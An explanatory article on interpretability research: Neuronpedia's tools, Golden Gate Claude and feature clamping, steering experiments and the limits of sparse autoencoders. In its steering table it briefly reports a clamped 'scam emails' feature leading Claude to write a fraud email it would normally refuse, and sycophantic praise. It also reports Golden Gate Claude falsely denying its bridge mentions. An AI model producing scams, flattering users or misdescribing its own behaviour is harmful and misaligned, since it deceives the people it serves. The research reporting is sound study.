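In March 2025 Lin released Neuronpedia's code and data to the public. Anyone can now set up a copy of the site, load their own model and features into it, and keep it private. The table compares the figures he gave then with those on the home page in October 2026.

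| | March 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Over 4 TB | Over 5 TB |
| Models | 11 | 40 |
| Features and similar items | Over 60 million | 50 million searchable |
| Explanations | Over 50 million | Not given |

The number of features has almost certainly grown. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) put the Gemma Scope 2 collection alone at more than 64 million items. The home page's figure of 50 million is therefore probably out of date or covers only part of the archive.

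The list includes different sizes and versions of the same model, and nearly half of its entries belong to Google's Gemma family. Recent additions include SAEs for Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. Individual researchers contributed several of these additions, and Alibaba supplied a set of its own.

Lin paid for the servers himself at first. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI and other threats to humanity's future, then funded a year's work from early 2024. By October 2026 the home page also listed Open Philanthropy, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic as supporters. Anthropic is also the source of many of the methods Neuronpedia presents. Its funding may affect which methods visitors see first, but gives no reason to distrust the data on a feature page. Decode, the organisation behind the site, also maintains SAELens, a widely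 used library for training SAEs.

### Tools beyond feature pages

Five tools had the most prominent places on the home page in October 2026, and only Gemma Scope 2 was a collection of features to browse. The other four show a model's internal state in different ways:

- **Circuit Tracer** draws a graph of the steps between a prompt and the model's next token. Its points are features and its lines show how strongly one feature influences another. The features usually come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.
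- **Assistant Axis** shows two answers from the model Llama 3.3 70B side by side. One is the normal answer. For the other, researchers limit how far the activations can move along a direction linked to the model's usual character as an assistant. Chanin and colleagues describe the limited version as less prone to harmful or flattering answers, though "not unbreakable".
- **Natural language autoencoders** turn an activation vector into a short passage of text. One language model writes the passage and a second tries to rebuild the vector from it. Training rewards passages that allow an accurate reconstruction.
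- **Jacobian lens** lists words for concepts that a model seems to be using without having written them. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Welcome to the J-Space*, asked a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens put "spiders" at the top of its list, although the word was not in the question.

A fifth tool, HeadVis, is a browser for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, count more than 36,000 heads across 37 models.

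The site still uses dictionary learning, both in its feature pages and in Circuit Tracer, but by late 2026 it is one method among several. The output of the newer methods can be easier to read, since a paragraph of English needs less interpretation than twenty snippets of text, but their errors can also be harder to notice. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the passages sometimes include invented details. One passage quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. False claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch than invented quotations, which a reader can easily check against the text.

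### What outsiders can check

Neuronpedia's main advantage as evidence is that outsiders can test what it shows. Anthropic's pages for Claude 3 Sonnet offered recorded examples, but the model was closed, so readers could not run their own sentences through its features. The models on Neuronpedia are open, so someone who suspects that the *Star Wars* feature responds to science fiction in general can enter a sentence about *Star Trek* and see whether the feature activates.

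Neuronpedia gives two labels for feature 1026 in one of Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5 described it as "phrases that introduce or emphasize a specific point or concept", while GPT-4o-mini linked it to the word "namely". The feature should also respond to "in particular" if the first label is right, but probably not if the second is, so a visitor could compare the labels by testing one sentence that contains the phrase. Without such a test, a visitor's understanding of the feature may depend on which model wrote the label they read.

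Outsiders can also check whole methods on open models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* examines the research behind the Jacobian lens and replicates its core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not work on that much older and smaller model. Both results could be right, because the method may need a more capable model. The GPT-2 test used its author's own implementation, so it supports the case for open models and published methods more than the case for Neuronpedia in particular.

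The site makes checks like these easier, but only if its own numbers are correct. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes how the team compared the software that now runs the site's tools with other programs on more than 50 models. The team found errors in some of the other programs this way and helped fix them. These comparisons can confirm that the site computes a feature's activity correctly, but not that the feature's label is right.

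### What the size of the archive leaves open

The number of features on Neuronpedia depends on the number and size of the SAEs researchers have trained, not on the quality of the features. GPT-2 Small alone has several sets of SAEs from different groups, so the same concept may appear in the total many times. A dead feature or one with a misleading label counts as much as one that someone has tested thoroughly.

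The number of explanations has the same problem, because a language model can write a label for almost any feature and nobody has to check it. Neuronpedia labels one feature of Gemma 3 27B "URLs starting with `://www`" and shows no score for the label. The examples on that page come from 238,145 passages of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. That is about 26 times the amount of text behind the original Gemma Scope labels, which gives rare concepts a better chance of appearing but doesn't test whether the label is correct.

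Researchers have developed better ways to score labels, including five methods introduced in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Cost is one obstacle to using them widely. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) note that writing labels with a leading model can be expensive and that scoring them costs even more. They also call many settings for automated labels "vibes-based", including the wording of the instructions and the choice of data given to the language model.

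Lin and Chanin tried feeding SAE features into a natural language autoencoder, which produced reasonable labels for some of them. They did not know why this sometimes worked and called the experiment "super unscientific". They also tried using the autoencoder to score existing labels. One approach rebuilt a vector from the label and compared it with the feature's direction, but the scores were almost always very bad. Comparing the label with the autoencoder's own description worked somewhat better. Neuronpedia offers these scores, but they are experimental and do not confirm that a label is correct.

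### Use by researchers and the public

Neuronpedia has been useful to researchers. Li and colleagues used its Gemma Scope labels for *ConceptViz*, and Bloom used its lists of features to present his findings. Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that in August 2025 Decode published a joint review of circuit tracing with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and the research group EleutherAI. Other papers cite the site, including the one by Heap and colleagues and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), although a citation doesn't show how much a study relied on it.

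Much less is known about the wider public. There appear to be no published figures on how many people without technical training use Neuronpedia, or on whether they understand features better afterwards. The game's 10,000 explanations show that some people were willing to take part, but not who they were or what they learned.

The closest evidence comes from a different kind of display. In *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built a chat interface with a chart of the model's behavioural traits, based on its activations and updated with each turn of the conversation. They report that it improved users' judgement of how a chatbot's behaviour was drifting. The study suggests that people can benefit from seeing information about a model's activations when it concerns their own conversation, but it did not test whether they can draw sound conclusions from a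 catalogue of millions of features. Their group, the MIT Media Lab, also worked with Neuronpedia on Drift Calibrator, a tool announced in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* in October 2026.

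## Golden Gate Claude: evidence from turning one feature up

A feature page mainly shows when a feature is active. Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic put on its chat website, claude.ai, let the public see what a model writes when someone turns a feature up.

### What users saw

Users switched to the model by clicking a Golden Gate logo. Anthropic warned that it might behave in unexpected or even jarring ways, and a line under each reply told users not to expect reasonable responses. The announcement gave three examples. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually said it looked like the bridge.

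Willison asked Golden Gate Claude for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to go with the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". When he asked for a chocolate-covered pretzel recipe, the answer had the usual ingredient list and seven numbered steps, but the ingredients included a gallon of seawater and a box of bridge bricks, and one step required a hot air balloon or a helicopter.

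The feature also affected replies that did not name the bridge. *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024) is a full conversation in which the model agreed to a game where it could not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. When the user then asked how it was doing, it described low fog that had cleared and sea winds blowing through the bay area.

Some users looked for similarities between Golden Gate Claude's behavior and human illness. In UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, a researcher describes giving selected replies to Claude 3 Opus as if they came from an interview with a dementia patient. Opus listed false memories, constant returns to the same topic and a lack of insight, along with fluent and grammatical speech. This describes the replies fairly, but Opus had been told that the speaker had dementia, so its answer is not evidence that the replies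 and dementia have a similar cause.

Anthropic wrote that the work made it more confident that "we're beginning to understand how large language models really work". A member of the Pantsbuild chat, a forum for software developers, called this a terrifying sentence, presumably because it implied that the company did not yet understand a product it was selling.

### Replies about the model's own digressions

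In some replies, the model commented on how constantly it mentioned the bridge. In riceissa's conversation, it initially denied that it kept mentioning the bridge and claimed that its first reply had not done so, although that reply had begun by welcoming the user to the bridge. After losing three rounds of the game, the model replied that it "clearly cannot resist mentioning the iconic Golden Gate Bridge".

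This admission came only after the user had pointed out the mistake, and chatbots often agree with a user who corrects them. The model made a few other comments without being corrected. Once, when asked who it was, it brought up San Francisco's landmarks and added that it would try to say this without mentioning "the massive bridge". In a forum comment, Fiora Starlight recalled that the model often tried to talk about other things and sometimes briefly succeeded. That fits the published conversation, but it is one person's recollection.

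Templeton and colleagues had seen something similar when they turned a feature for hatred and slurs up to 20 times its highest observed strength. Claude alternated between racist statements and harsh criticism of itself for making them. The researchers found this unnerving, partly because it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) later provided more systematic evidence by examining steered models that break off an answer and try again. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 7.4% of its replies, and in 31.7% when its instructions told it to monitor itself. Setting 26 features to zero reduced the rate by 25%, so those features contribute to the behaviour but don't fully explain it. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of self-correction. It learned to attempt corrections, but their effectiveness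 did not improve to the same degree. Golden Gate Claude's broken promises to avoid the bridge look similar, although we don't know whether they had the same cause.

### How clamping works

Anthropic's method for turning a feature up is clamping, which fixes its strength at a chosen value whatever the text. Templeton and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix to *Scaling Monosemanticity*:

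1. The model processes the text as usual up to its middle layer, which gives an activation vector **x** for each token.
2. The SAE computes the strength of every feature and rebuilds the vector from them. Subtracting this reconstruction from **x** gives the reconstruction error.
3. The researchers replace the strength of one feature with the chosen value, keep all the other strengths, and rebuild the vector again.
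4. They add the reconstruction error back.
5. The remaining layers run on the new vector and produce the output.

This happens at every token in both the user's message and the model's reply, so the feature stays turned up even if the model starts to correct itself.

Adding the error back ensures that only the chosen feature changes. Without it, the later layers would run on an imperfect copy of the activations, and the output might change for reasons unrelated to the bridge.

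The procedure amounts to a short formula. The original vector is the sum of the reconstruction and the error. Step 3 changes one term of the reconstruction, from *f*ᵢ(**x**)**d**ᵢ to *c***d**ᵢ, where *c* is the chosen value and **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction, with a length of 1. Everything else stays the same, so the new vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

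Clamping adds *c* times the feature's direction when the feature is inactive and less when the text is already about the bridge, so the feature's contribution always comes to *c*. The other features and the error drop out of the formula, so clamping works equally well whether the rest of the dictionary is good or bad. Golden Gate Claude is therefore evidence about one direction rather than about the other 34 million or so.

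### The strength of the clamp

Templeton and colleagues give clamped values as multiples of the highest strength they observed for the feature in the SAE's training data. In the paper, when they clamp the bridge feature to 10 times that maximum, the model identifies itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the strength used in the public demo. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce the demo on an open model and noted that he did not know all the details of Anthropic's method. In riceissa's conversation, the model still gave its name as Claude and described itself as a computer program. The demo may have used a weaker setting than the one in the paper, but a different question or chance could also explain this response.

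A value of 10 times the maximum is far outside the feature's normal range. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to leave that range to get interesting results. They suspect that this is because features with related meanings tend to be active together. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the most active features include the following:

- the Golden Gate Bridge feature itself
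- a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages
- a feature for words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
- a feature for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

Clamping raises only one member of the group, so it may need a much higher value to have a similar effect. But at around 100 times the maximum, the model usually produces nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

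To illustrate the size of these changes with invented numbers, suppose an activation vector has a length of 64 and the bridge feature has a maximum strength of 5. The text is about something else, so the feature is inactive, and its direction is perpendicular to the vector. Clamping the feature to 50, ten times its maximum, adds a vector 78% as long as the original and increases the total length to √(64² + 50²), or about 81.

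| Clamped value | Multiple of the maximum | Length of the new vector | Angle from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 64.2 | 4° |
| 50 | 10 | 81.2 | 38° |
| 500 | 100 | 504.1 | 83° |

Most transformers rescale the vector to a standard length before each layer uses it, so enlarging one part of the vector shrinks the rest. In the example, a clamp at 50 reduces the original content to 79% of its size, and a clamp at 500 reduces it to 13%. This may be why a moderately clamped model can still write a recipe while an extremely clamped one repeats a single token.

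The length of 64 is realistic for a model with 4,096 dimensions, because Templeton and colleagues scaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. Anthropic has not published the number of dimensions for Claude 3 Sonnet, so nobody outside the company can work out the true proportions.

### "A precise, surgical change"

Anthropic described the clamp as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations at a very basic level. This accurately describes where the change is made. The researchers move the activations along one known direction at one layer, without changing the model's weights, and can restore its normal behaviour by removing the clamp.

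But the change is large, and it affects other features too. Feature directions are often not perpendicular, so moving the activations along one direction also moves them along neighbouring ones. In the example above, suppose the direction for Alcatraz has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the direction for the bridge. A clamp at 50 would then raise the reading for Alcatraz by 0.4 × 50 = 20, or four times the bridge feature's maximum. Later layers might respond as if the text were about several San Francisco landmarks at once.

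The clamp also affects answers where the bridge is irrelevant. If it had only added mentions of the bridge, Willison would still have received a usable recipe. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, estimates that steering usually lowers a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than 5%, but does more damage to the coherence of its answers. The post also points out that Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge where it didn't belong, rather than strategically steering conversations towards it.

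Anthropic contrasted clamping with two more familiar ways of changing a model's behaviour. A system prompt is text that a developer adds to every conversation, such as an instruction to pretend to be a bridge. The model processes it like any other text, so it affects the activations only through the model's normal computations. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on chosen examples, and the developer may not know which internal changes produce the new behaviour. With clamping, researchers choose an internal quantity and set it directly, without adding text or doing any training.

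This difference might explain why the model misdescribed its own behaviour in riceissa's conversation. Clamping a feature adds no text to the input, so the model had no instruction about the bridge to refer to, as it could have had with a system prompt. But models also misdescribe their behaviour without any steering, so one conversation isn't enough to show that clamping was the cause.

Visitors could not tell from the replies alone whether Anthropic had used a prompt. The evidence that it had not came from Anthropic's published method and from later experiments in which other people steered open models with SAE features.

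### From a label to an effect

The best evidence from the experiment is that the feature's effect matched the label that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had already given it, based on the texts that activate it. When they turned the feature up in conversations where it was inactive, the model began to write about the Golden Gate Bridge. This would not have happened if the feature had only tracked the topic and had no influence on the output.

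The result doesn't show what the feature does at its normal strength. A better test is to set a feature to zero in a text that naturally activates it and see how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues did this with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The model had to get from Bryant to Los Angeles, from there to California, and then to Sacramento. The researchers measured how much each active feature contributed to its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

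These features were at their natural strengths, so the result is better evidence about ordinary use than a clamp at 10 times the maximum. It also shows that a feature's strength is a poor guide to its importance. The California feature was only the 97th most active across the sentence, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked because other prompts gave less clear results. They report no test of this kind for the bridge feature.

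Other directions might also have made the model talk about the bridge. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to 5 times its maximum activation caused the model to mention a bridge when it otherwise would not. So a direction that makes the model mention a bridge isn't necessarily the model's only representation of one.

The researchers compared some features with directions they had found without dictionary learning. For each of seven concepts, they took the model's average activations on one or two texts that contained the concept and subtracted its average activations on similar texts that did not. They then added different multiples of the resulting direction to the model's activations. For two concepts, gender bias and agreement, these directions steered the model about as well as the features did. For the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and the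 manufacture of methamphetamine), only the features worked.

The comparison favours dictionary learning because Templeton and colleagues chose cases where steering with features had already succeeded, and gave the simpler method only a few examples to learn from. They acknowledged that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples. The bridge was not among the concepts they named, so the comparison doesn't show that Golden Gate Claude needed dictionary learning.

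The bridge is also an unusually easy concept to recognise. A single mention in an answer about pretzels is enough to show that the clamp has had an effect. The paper reports steering results for about fifteen features, and many of them represent less obvious concepts:

| Feature | Multiple of its maximum | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | The model called the user an unmatched genius for "inventing" an old saying |
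| Scam emails | 10 | It wrote an email asking for money that it would normally refuse to write |
| Inner conflict | 2 | It admitted that it could not forget a word on request |
| AI assistant | −2 | It described itself as a person who was there to help |
| Addition in code | 5 | It treated a function that multiplies two numbers as one that adds them |

These results make it unlikely that the bridge was a lucky exception. However, the researchers chose the examples, and the paper doesn't report how often a random feature affects the output in line with its label. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months later, describes the earlier experiments as qualitative. The suitable strength also varies by feature. If someone tries several strengths and keeps the one that gives the expected behaviour, a striking result is easier to find.

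### The code error feature

The feature for errors in code provides better evidence than the bridge feature, because Templeton and colleagues turned it both up and down and got opposite effects. They gave the model the text of a Python session in which someone defines a function that adds two numbers and then runs it on 1 and 2. The model had to predict what would appear next.

In the first experiment, the code was correct, but clamping the feature to 3 times its maximum made the model predict an error message instead of an answer. The message wrongly indicated that Python could not add two whole numbers.

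In the second experiment, the code contained the misspelling "rihgt". The model normally predicted an error message, because Python doesn't recognise the misspelled name. With the feature clamped to −5 times its maximum, it predicted 3, the output the code would have given if spelled correctly.

In the third experiment, the researchers kept the negative clamp and added a marker to the end of the text to signal a new line of code. The model rewrote the function with the right spelling and then predicted the correct answer.

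A positive clamp alone might mean only that the feature makes error messages more likely, just as the bridge feature makes mentions of the bridge more likely. The second result is also compatible with this explanation, since pushing such a feature down would leave the number 3 as an obvious alternative. The third result is harder to explain this way because the model changed the faulty code itself. That suggests the feature is connected to how the model processes the mistake as well as to the error message.

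The researchers warned that the rewriting was sensitive to the details of the prompt. The negative clamp is also unnatural, because the encoder never produces negative strengths and so no text could put the feature in this state. Setting the feature to zero would have come closer to testing what the model does without it. Still, the experiments tested three specific predictions about how a program would continue, whereas Golden Gate Claude mainly showed that one topic became more common.

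The addition feature in the table has a similar strength. Given a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model normally answered 2. With the feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, it answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs. The clamp changed both the answer and the description to fit addition.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed model, so outsiders couldn't repeat Anthropic's experiment on it. Louapre, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, tried a similar experiment with the Eiffel Tower on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller open model from Meta. As far as he knew, nobody had publicly reproduced the Golden Gate demo before.

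He searched Neuronpedia and found a feature in layer 15 of the model's 32 layers whose top examples clearly refer to the tower. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77. He first steered the model on the site by adding different multiples of the feature's direction to the activations, and found that the best strength depended on the question. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 but produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When he asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, while at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower.

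To find a strength that worked well overall, Louapre tested a range of them on 50 prompts. A separate language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it referred to the Eiffel Tower, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. He combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. Fluent answers that ignore the tower and gibberish about the tower therefore both score zero.

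Below a strength of about 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often but became less fluent and less likely to follow instructions. At higher strengths, it stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings such as "E E E E E". The useful range was roughly 7 to 9, and the best value was 8.5, although the scores were noisy.

Louapre then compared steering at 8.5 with a system prompt that told the model to refer to the tower in every response. Over 400 prompts, the system prompt had a combined score of 1.67 and steering had 0.44. The steered answers averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The prompted answers averaged 1.55 for fluency. Steering's combined score is lower than all three of its averages because many answers did well on one measure and got a zero on another.

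This fits the AxBench benchmark results and is a fair challenge to anyone who took Golden Gate Claude as evidence that clamping is a good way to control a model. But the ratings don't measure everything visitors enjoyed about the demo. Louapre observed that the prompted model seemed to mention the tower as if to meet a requirement, rather than working it into the answer naturally.

He also found that clamping the feature worked better than adding a fixed amount, since it produced more references to the tower without making the answers worse. This is possibly because clamping counteracts other parts of the model that suppress the feature, but he did not test this explanation. Making the model's choice of words less random and penalizing repetition made the answers more fluent.

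Louapre found that steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers was only slightly better than steering one. This doesn't rule out the suggestion by Templeton and colleagues that a single feature needs an extreme value because its companions are inactive. Louapre chose only features that referred unambiguously to the tower and left out those for Paris, towers in general and famous landmarks, so his test combined several versions of the same concept rather than the related concepts that would normally accompany it.

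Louapre's usable strengths were much lower than Anthropic's, relative to the feature's maximum. His best value was less than twice the maximum, and strengths above 20 almost always led to gibberish. He wrote that it was unclear how Anthropic could use 5 to 10 times the maximum without breaking the model. Part of the explanation may be that the same multiple can be a larger change in one model than in another. The activation vectors in layer 15 of Llama have a typical length of about 15, so 10 times the feature's maximum would be about three times as long as the whole vector. In the invented example for Claude, the same multiple was only 78% as long as the whole vector. If the maximum for Anthropic's feature was similarly small compared with the length of Claude's activation vectors, a clamp at 10 times the maximum would have been a much milder change than in Llama. This is a guess without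 the true lengths for Claude. Anthropic also had a much larger model and may have chosen an especially suitable feature.

The reproduction confirms that a feature found by looking at its top examples can make a different model talk about a landmark, and even claim to be one. It also shows that this can take a lot of adjustment. It covers only one concept in one small model, so we can't infer from it how much work Anthropic's own demo took.

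### Later public demonstrations

Visitors to Golden Gate Claude could not choose the feature or its strength. Goodfire's interface for Llama-3-8B, which McGrath introduced four months later, let users adjust features themselves alongside a normal chat window. In a later example with Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire turned up a feature to make the model talk like a pirate while it described the Andromeda Galaxy. For each strength, Claude scored the answers from 0 to 100 on whether they were both coherent and suitably piratical. Like Louapre's combined score, this method counts an incoherent answer as a failure even if it strongly expresses the chosen concept.

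In 2025 Goodfire applied the same idea to pictures in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, which introduced Paint With Ember, a tool based on the image generator SDXL-Turbo. At the layer Goodfire chose, the model divides a picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each with its own activation vector. An SAE with 10,240 features breaks down these vectors much as it would token vectors. Users pick a concept and paint it onto the canvas, and the tool changes activations only in the painted patches. Golden Gate Claude's clamp, by contrast, applied to every token.

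Most of the concepts in the tool are blends of several features, because single features were too fine-grained to be convenient. Goodfire found no single feature for a whole cat's head. Painting with a blend produced a cat's head, but painting with only the strongest feature in the blend produced a different-looking creature. The images show the problem that Templeton and colleagues suspected in language models, where a single feature may be only part of what the model normally uses.

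The effect of some single features depended on what else was in the picture. One seems to represent hands on a face in distress. When Goodfire applied it to non-human figures, a monkey put its paws to its face instead of growing human hands, and a character from the game *Minecraft* used its block-shaped arms. This is more informative than if the feature had added the same object every time. Other features were active only in the corners or along the top edge of a picture, and Goodfire warned that their labels and sample images were often misleading.

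## How much of the model the features captured

Golden Gate Claude needed only one good feature, so it doesn't show how well a whole dictionary describes the model. Templeton and colleagues published several measurements relevant to that question. They trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, all at the same layer halfway through the model. The features therefore miss anything the model represents only in earlier or later layers.

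### Variance explained and dead features

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Variance explained compares the SAE's error with the error from guessing the average activation vector **x̄** every time:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

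A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than the average vector scores 0%. Because the formula uses squared distances, a score of 65% corresponds to an error about √0.35, or 59%, as long as the typical distance between an activation vector and the average. The score doesn't show whether the missing part matters to the model's output.

Many of the features were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as not being active on any of 10 million tokens at the end of training. The numbers of live features below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

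| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Press reports of around 10 million features were therefore close to the live total, while 34 million is the size of the SAE rather than the number of concepts it found. Some dead features may just be rare, since a feature that is active once in 100 million tokens on average would have about a 90% chance of never activating in the test sample. The researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

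### The London borough test

To find out how completely the features cover a subject, Templeton and colleagues took families of related concepts and looked for a feature for each member:

1. They gave the model a short text that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active features and had Claude 3 Sonnet write a label for each.
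3. A person read the five labels and decided whether any of them picked out the concept as the most important part of the feature.

The third step was fairly strict. A label about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would not count, but one about mid-20th-century physicists, *especially* Feynman, would barely pass.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model clearly had information about the rest, and the researchers concluded that it contains many more features than they had found.

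The test could miss a feature that exists, for example if a borough's feature was the sixth most active or had a label that mentioned only London. But coverage increased with dictionary size, as we would expect if the smaller dictionaries really lacked some of the features.

### The frequency rule

Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it came up in the training text. Templeton and colleagues tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. The counts were imperfect because a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

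In each dictionary, the researchers looked for the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature. It was always slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With about 12 million live features, a concept that comes up once in 12 million tokens has slightly better than even odds. For a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens, the calculation is

$$\text{live features needed} \approx \frac{1}{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{1/1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

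This is about 85 times as many live features as the largest dictionary has. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if an SAE needs a certain number of examples of each concept to learn it, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. The computation required depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of training, so it would rise by a factor of about 85 × 85, or roughly 7,000, if the share of dead features stayed the same.

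The rule extrapolates a long way from three dictionaries. The SAEs and Claude 3 Sonnet also learned from similar mixtures of text, so a concept that was rare in one's training data was usually rare in the other's, and the researchers could not tell which frequency mattered more.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction, because several broader features can express it together. Templeton and colleagues gave the example of New York City, which a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York State would together identify. The missing boroughs might be present this way too. The test therefore measures how many concepts a visitor to the feature browser could find under their own name, and the dictionary may hold more information about London than that count indicates.

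### Limits the researchers called fundamental

Templeton and colleagues divided the limitations of their work into superficial ones, which arose because the work was early, and fundamental ones, which need new research. One superficial limitation was that the SAEs' training text contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. Three of the other limitations directly concern how much of the model the features captured.

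There is no ground truth, and the SAE's loss is only a proxy for interpretability, so the researchers had no principled way to decide how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. They could study precisely how the loss fell as dictionaries grew without knowing whether a lower loss brought them closer to their real goal.

Several layers of a language model may each contribute part of a feature, because training does not force the model to compute a concept within one layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls this cross-layer superposition. Training an SAE on the residual stream helps, because the stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers. But an SAE in the middle of the model will still miss any part of a feature that later layers supply.

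Finding all of the model's features may be impractical. The researchers had no estimate of how many there were, but thought it quite likely that the set they had found was "orders of magnitude short". They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet had.

They also believed that shrinkage, the loss of feature strength that the sparsity penalty causes, significantly harmed performance at every dictionary size. They were not certain that counting features was the right way to think about the problem, and they regarded features and superposition as a useful theory that still needed a lot of testing.

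### GPT-4 with reconstructed activations

Two weeks after *Scaling Monosemanticity*, OpenAI published a more direct test of what a dictionary leaves out. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. They then replaced the activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on it.

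When reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its pretraining computation. Each further improvement in prediction takes much more computation than the last, so this doesn't mean GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities. But it is a large loss for a change at one layer, and it shows that the reconstruction error contained information the model uses.

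On an older measure, the same SAE scored 98.2%. That measure compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by setting the activations to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's prediction loss is normally 2.00, rises to 2.18 with the reconstruction and reaches 12.00 with zeros. The score is then

$$\frac{12.00-2.18}{12.00-2.00} = 98.2\%$$

Setting the residual stream to zero removes nearly everything the model has computed up to that point, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with pretraining compute for this reason. The 98.2% also can't be compared with the 79% from *Towards Monosemanticity*, which replaced only the output of a single MLP layer and left the rest of the residual stream intact.

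Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions, but some error may remain at any size. The formula that Gao and colleagues used to relate error to dictionary size fitted the data much better when it included a constant error term. That remaining error might be noise, or the activations might contain structures that an SAE can't represent. They also wrote that many of the texts activating their features, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single concept well enough.

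### Feature absorption

A dictionary can also have a feature for a concept that fails to activate on some examples of that concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, because a word's first letter is easy to check. One feature in a Gemma Scope dictionary was active on most tokens that start with S but not on the token "short". A feature for the word "short", in its various spellings, was active instead.

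The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "the word 'short'" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1 on the token "short". If the SAE has a separate feature for each, both are active and the penalty is 2λ. The "short" feature can instead point along the sum of the two directions, which has length √2. It then reconstructs the same vector by itself, with a penalty of about 1.41λ, as long as the "starts with S" feature stays off. Training therefore favours the second arrangement. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

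Tests on artificial data with four known features confirmed the mechanism. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When a specific feature occurred only in the presence of a more general one, the SAE's general feature failed to activate exactly where the specific one was active.

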